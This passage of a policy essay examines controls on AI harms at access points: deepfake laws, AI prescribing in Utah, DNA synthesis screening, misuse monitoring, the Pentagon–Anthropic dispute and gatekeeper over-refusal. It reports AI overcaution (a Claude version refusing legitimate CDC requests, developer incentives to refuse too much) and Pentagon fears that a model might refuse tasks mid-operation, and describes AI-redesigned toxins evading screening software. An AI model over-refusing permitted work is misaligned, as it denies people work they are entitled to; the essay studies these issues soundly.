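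Some rules on deepfakes may still be constitutional under these rulings. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires an identifiable person, an intimate image and a lack of consent, and excludes matters of public concern. Political parody falls outside it unless it is also sexual. Courts have long allowed laws against fraud and defamation, which require a false statement and a victim. The election laws targeted a less definite harm, the effect of a misleading video on voters, and required officials or judges to separate deception from satire during a campaign.

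A law against a tool can also be too broad. xAI sued in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns such apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Banning the tool lets the law act before someone makes an intimate fake, but the ban can also cover lawful pictures. Lawmakers could more easily defend a ban on publishing such fakes in court, though it would apply only after the picture had been made.

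### A licensed use: AI prescribing in Utah

A government can also restrict an activity to those who meet conditions it sets. Prescribing medicine, for example, normally requires a licensed human. Utah has an office that can relax state rules for companies testing AI. In a pilot that began in the state on October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which the company calls a first in the United States. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

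The acne system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Becker's Hospital Review describes three stages of supervision:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it takes effect.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

As with medicines approval, the number of patients exposed grows as evidence accumulates. But 100 patients provide little evidence about rare mistakes. If the physicians find no serious error among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. Those limits are probably acceptable for skin creams, whose worst effects are usually mild, but they would be alarming for blood thinners.

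Weekly sampling is also slow to reveal problems. Suppose the system makes a serious error in one prescription out of 500 and issues 1,000 a week, of which a physician checks 20. The physician will see an error about once every 25 weeks, by which time about 50 patients will have been affected. Checking every prescription would reveal errors much sooner, but would use up most of the physician time that the system is supposed to save.

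The licence is enforceable because a patient needs a pharmacist to supply a prescription medicine. Anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot what to do about acne, but a pharmacist won't accept the chatbot's answer as a prescription. Licensing would work less well for services without a gatekeeper, such as AI therapy, because users can get the whole service from an unlicensed model.

### A guarded physical step: DNA synthesis

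Some harms require a physical product that a seller can refuse to supply. Biologists, for example, order custom DNA from companies that make it from a sequence sent over the internet. Companies that screen orders use software to compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and a specialist examines any order that matches. They also check who the customer is and whether the customer has a legitimate reason for wanting the DNA, and they can refuse the order or contact the authorities.

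Screening doesn't depend on which AI model a customer used, if any, so it works even against someone using an open model with all its safeguards removed. The burden is fairly small because few honest customers order dangerous sequences, and most of those customers work for an institution that can vouch for them. Screening also takes place before the harm, which matters most when the harm is irreversible.

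Most screening of gene synthesis orders has been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, commit to screening, and the group estimates that they have about 80% of the world's capacity. In 2024 the Biden administration told researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement for that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. At the start of 2026 no federal law required every American seller to screen. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill that would require it. The European Commission had proposed a similar requirement in December 2025.

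The most obvious gap in DNA screening is that some companies don't do it, so a customer refused by one seller can try another. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, so those machines need built-in screening. Screening software can also miss dangerous sequences. In a test that became public in 2024, researchers at MIT ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. The shipments were legal, but they suggest that many companies' checks were easy to pass.

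AI has made the comparison harder. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. They worked only on computers and didn't make any of the proteins. They told the software's developers about the problem before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, though missing even 3% is worrying when the aim is to stop a biological attack.

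Screening is still among the strongest controls on AI-assisted biological harm, because it blocks a step that a better model can't perform by itself. Making screening compulsory would close the most obvious gap at modest cost. Screening does nothing against harms that don't require buying screened materials, including most hacking and fraud.

### The cost of monitoring

Precise rules let more harmless activity continue, but someone has to know enough to distinguish it from harmful activity. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that companies hosting models look for misuse after the fact. This is easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an analyst can compare an account's history, which may contain hundreds of requests, with an attack that has already happened. But the company must keep and examine private conversations, and this approach can't cover models that people run themselves.

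If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and staff spend five minutes reviewing one in every 10,000, the reviews take more than 800 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 100 people. AI can do the first reading for much less money, but human reviewers still have to deal with its false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that defences outside the model put costs on everyone else, while developers keep the profits from good uses. They think developers should bear some of those costs, but see no legal tool that would make them do so.

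A New York City hiring law shows how hard it is to detect violations without enough monitoring. Since July 2023, employers that rely heavily on automated tools to choose staff have had to publish an audit of those tools for race and sex bias. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. The others hadn't necessarily broken the law, because each employer decides whether its tool influences decisions enough to be covered, and outsiders can't see how the employer decides.

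The city relied mainly on complaints, but applicants seldom know when a computer has rejected them. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had received only two complaints in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

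## Abuse of control over access, and the safeguards against it

Preventing harm by controlling access requires giving someone the power to refuse it, and whoever holds that power next may use it differently. For example, a bank that can refuse a fraudster can also refuse a gun shop, and a government that can keep chips from a weapons laboratory can also keep them from a whole country.

### Denying and watching

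*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how governments get such power. Businesses gather around a few hubs because hubs are efficient. A bank, for example, joins the messaging system that other banks already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can then use it to coerce others, even though nobody built it for that purpose. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran that applied even to foreign companies with no American presence. Those companies couldn't ignore the sanctions, because the United States is so important to the global financial network.

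Farrell and Newman distinguish the "chokepoint effect", a government's power to cut someone off from a hub, from the "panopticon effect", its power to learn from what passes through the hub. The latter is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. A government can have one power without the other. In their account, the United States and its allies had both over financial messaging, but the United States had only the panopticon effect over the internet, because it lacked domestic institutions that could demand other countries' removal from the network.

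AI companies also differ in how much they can deny and how much they can see.

| Company | What it can deny | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | New chips | Who buys them |
| Cloud provider | Computing time | Who the customer is and how much it computes |
| Developer of a hosted model | Any single request | The conversation itself |
| Payment firm | Payments | Who pays whom |

A chip seller can treat a customer unfairly but learns little about that customer. The developer of a hosted model can refuse one request and allow the next, but only because it can read users' requests, which may include medical worries or a draft article attacking the government. Controls closer to the user therefore block fewer legitimate uses but increase the danger of surveillance.

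### Operation Choke Point

In November 2012, lawyers at the US Justice Department proposed to fight consumer fraud by investigating the banks and payment processors that served fraudulent merchants. They called this Operation Choke Point and issued 60 subpoenas between February and August 2013. Separately, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, had published a list of merchants it associated with high risk. The list included businesses that can be legal, such as payday lenders (who make short-term loans), pawnbrokers, and sellers of guns and tobacco.

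Republicans in Congress accused the Justice Department and the FDIC of attacking lawful businesses. The House Oversight Committee's *DOJ’s Operation Choke Point Secretly Pressured Banks to Cut Ties* (2014) concluded that the Justice Department had created the operation to "choke out" companies it disliked. The committee's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation’s (FDIC) Involvement in ‘Operation Choke Point’* (2014) accused senior FDIC officials of opposing payday lending on personal grounds.

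Internal reviews were less critical. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC’s Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015) called the agency's part in the operation "inconsequential" and found no evidence that the FDIC had used the list to target banks. Among 23 banks, the auditors found no pressure to drop listed merchants other than payday lenders. But FDIC staff had used "moral suasion", or informal pressure, to discourage some banks from processing payments for payday lenders. According to American Banker, the Justice Department's review found that the department's lawyers held negative opinions of payday lenders but had not abused their authority. The review also found that staff were "clearly pleased" by the operation's effect on the industry, the Daily Signal reported.

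The FDIC audit's conclusions are less reassuring than they sound. The 23 banks weren't a statistical sample, and the auditors couldn't count the FDIC's letters to banks about payment processing because the FDIC kept no central record of them. Banks also didn't need an order to end relationships. According to American Banker's *FDIC Still Facing Heat Despite Efforts to Calm Choke Point Waters*, the FDIC's chairman told Congress that the list had led banks to think they should do so, and he called this a "failure".

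The audit's most striking example was loans against expected tax refunds, which weren't on the list. Three banks had resisted requests to stop offering them. To gather evidence against one of them, the FDIC sent hundreds of examiners on unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states. By April 2012 all three banks had stopped offering the loans. The FDIC had drafted a policy on these loans in 2010 but never finished it, so the banks had no published rule to follow or challenge. The auditors criticised how the FDIC had acted but found that it had the legal authority to act.

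Operation Choke Point ended under the next president. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Operation Choke Point Terminated* (2017) describes a letter in which the Justice Department confirmed this and promised not to discourage banks from serving lawful industries.

### NRA v. Vullo

The Supreme Court considered a more direct kind of pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that, after a school shooting in 2018, New York's then chief financial regulator, Maria Vullo, offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to drop it, but may not threaten them with legal penalties to punish the group's speech.

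This limit matters for AI because a government could silence a critic by pressuring the company that provides the critic's model, hosting or payments. But it would have done little to protect payday lenders, since lending money isn't speech. The victim also has to find out about a private conversation and prove that it contained a threat. Even the NRA has struggled to get damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018. That defence should be harder to use for anything officials do after the Supreme Court's ruling.

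### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Controlling access to AI depends partly on developers refusing dangerous uses. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused the government.

The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used a special version of Claude since March 2025 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree.

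Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws meant to protect government systems from sabotage.

The Pentagon's main argument is that soldiers can't depend on a supplier that reserves the right to decide which lawful operations its product may support. Thayer (2026) writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company can decline the government's business, but that the district court gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. The Pentagon also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic answers that AI isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance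 violates fundamental rights. It also says the government punished it for its views.

The sabotage argument is weak. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The day after the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. A better argument is that a model's training might lead it to refuse a task, even if Anthropic has no secret access to it. But the Pentagon can test each model before using it and buy another company's if it isn't satisfied.

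Nobody disputes that last right, and Anthropic's chief executive had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. The abuse was the attempt to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic even on work unrelated to the military. If it succeeded, other developers would learn that they could lose most of their customers for refusing the government one use.

The courts have disagreed. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the government had retaliated unlawfully and had not given Anthropic a hearing first. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought it reasonable to worry that an "overly constrained"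 model might shut down during an operation.

The courts may disagree partly because the law Judge Lin applied covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the law before the Washington court covers sabotage by any person. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would agree to hear it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the procurements that the second law covers.

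### Why private gatekeepers refuse too much

Companies can refuse too many customers even when no official wants them to. Suppose a bank has 100 customers in a risky trade and earns $2,000 a year from each. One of them is a fraudster, and the bank will face a $500,000 penalty for serving him. Keeping all 100 would earn the bank $200,000, less than the penalty, so it closes every account. If an account is worth $10,000 a year to each of the 99 honest customers, together they lose $990,000 a year. That could easily exceed the damage from the fraud, but the bank bears none of it.

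A larger penalty leads to more wrongful refusals unless the bank can tell the customers apart. If a check costs $1,000 per customer and reliably finds the fraudster, the bank can spend $100,000 checking all 100 customers, keep the 99 honest ones and still make $98,000. Regulators can therefore reduce wrongful refusals by specifying an affordable check and promising not to punish companies that carry it out properly. The promise has to be narrow, or companies will do the paperwork and stop looking for fraud.

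AI developers face similar incentives, because a dangerous answer can bring a lawsuit or a scandal, while a needless refusal usually annoys just one customer. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A graduate student with the same question would probably have had nobody to contact. Government orders can also cut off legitimate users. In June, Anthropic shut down two models for everyone after the government ordered it to exclude foreigners.

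### Concentration and lobbying

Officials can supervise five companies much more easily than 5,000, but five companies can more easily organise to influence the officials. If a favourable rule is worth $1 billion to an industry with five equal members, each gains $200 million and has good reason to pay for lobbyists. With 5,000 equal members, each gains $200,000 and may leave the lobbying to others. Sastry and colleagues warn that as governments gain control over compute, companies may try to use that control to benefit themselves. A large developer might support strict licensing, for example, because compliance costs are a greater burden for smaller rivals.

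Governments also become dependent on the companies they are supposed to control. At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a security risk, but he also warned he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. After the designation, federal agencies continued to discuss using Anthropic's Mythos model. A government that depends on a developer may hesitate to punish it for a real safety violation.

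More competition would protect customers from unfair refusals, because those rejected by one developer could go to another. But fraudsters could do the same. Justified refusals therefore work best at chokepoints, where customers have few alternatives, but unfair refusals also do the most damage there.

### Which safeguards would help

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for controlling compute:

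- leave out small-scale computing and chips that aren't for AI
- use methods that protect privacy
- restrict access in advance only where punishment afterwards wouldn't be enough, such as for catastrophes that nobody could pay for
- review the controls at least once a year
- write legal protections into the controls, including public consultation, judicial review, internal inspectors and protection for whistleblowers

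The guardrail that would protect the most people is to regulate only large clusters of data-centre AI chips, which would leave almost everyone's computers alone. By one estimate, these chips were about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. But governments will want to lower the size threshold as training methods improve. A law could require the legislature to approve any reduction, which would be slow but would prevent officials from widening their own powers unnoticed.

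**Legal authority.** Every refusal that an official requires should rest on a law that sets out what the official must prove. Broad authority isn't enough, since the FDIC's auditors found that even its campaign against tax-refund loans was within its powers. The more specific law that Judge Lin applied required Hegseth to find in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the record didn't show which alternatives he had considered. The government admitted procedural errors, and Lin could strike down the designation partly because she could compare Hegseth's actions with written steps.

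Officials should have to notify a company and hear its case before excluding it, except in an emergency, when a hearing should follow within days. Anthropic's exclusion took effect immediately, and the company saw the documents behind one designation only after it sued. It won a temporary order against that designation in about three weeks, but waited more than six months for a ruling on the other. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued, partly because it didn't want to manage military purchasing during a conflict. A small company might not survive such a wait. Private gatekeepers that dominate a market should also have to give reasons for their decisions and let a person review them.

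Agencies should publish how many refusals they request, under which law and for what type of customer. After the controversy, the FDIC began to record when its staff told banks to close deposit accounts, and it barred them from doing so solely because a customer might harm a bank's reputation. The auditors noted that the new policy didn't explicitly cover other services, such as loans. Agencies have to include informal requests in what they publish, or officials will make more of them. Some security cases need to stay secret, but a court or an independent inspector can still see them.

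**Narrow data collection.** Cloud companies can limit their checks to customers who buy very large amounts of computing, and use information they already have for billing. Sastry and colleagues also describe possible technology that would show a regulator only whether a computation followed the rules. Conversations with hosted models are harder to protect. The Pentagon's version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores. This protects military secrets but prevents Anthropic from checking whether the Pentagon is obeying Anthropic's terms. For public users, a reasonable compromise is to delete conversations after a short period unless they are suspicious, and to require a court order before the government can read them.

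An expiry date forces a control's supporters to defend it again, whereas a review lets officials keep the control by doing nothing. The protection is modest, because legislatures often renew powers out of habit. Congress repeatedly extended the temporary surveillance powers it had created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the last of them lapsed only in 2020. Short terms seem most useful for numerical limits on chips, because those limits become outdated quickly.

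Courts are the most important safeguard, because the others do little if officials can ignore them. But courts are weakest in national security cases, where judges are reluctant to overrule the government, and much of the control over AI will probably fall under national security.

### Whether a general restriction would be safer

A general restriction on AI development, such as a ban on training models above a certain size, gives officials fewer chances to favour a friend or punish a critic than a system in which they decide on each customer separately. Every exemption reduces that advantage. Under the treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an international agency could exempt particular systems and revise the list of forbidden research, so a company would have a lot to gain from its favour.

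A research ban would also require much wider surveillance. To prevent every violation, officials would have to watch everyone who might commit one, whereas a bank fighting fraud only has to watch its own customers. The draft treaty's interviews and tracking would therefore include researchers who had done nothing suspicious. The agency's power would also be harder to escape. A customer refused by one bank can try another, but a scientist forbidden to work on a method could not legally do so in any member country.

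Controls on access are less dangerous than a general restriction on AI research, as long as they stay separate and aim at particular harms. A payment firm that refuses to serve nudify sites doesn't need to know who owns which chips. The difference is much smaller for chip controls aimed at a whole country, such as the November 2026 rule, because officials need to know who is behind every large customer. If a government combined chip registries, cloud records and model conversations in one database, it would have most of the surveillance that a general restriction needs, even if it never banned any research.
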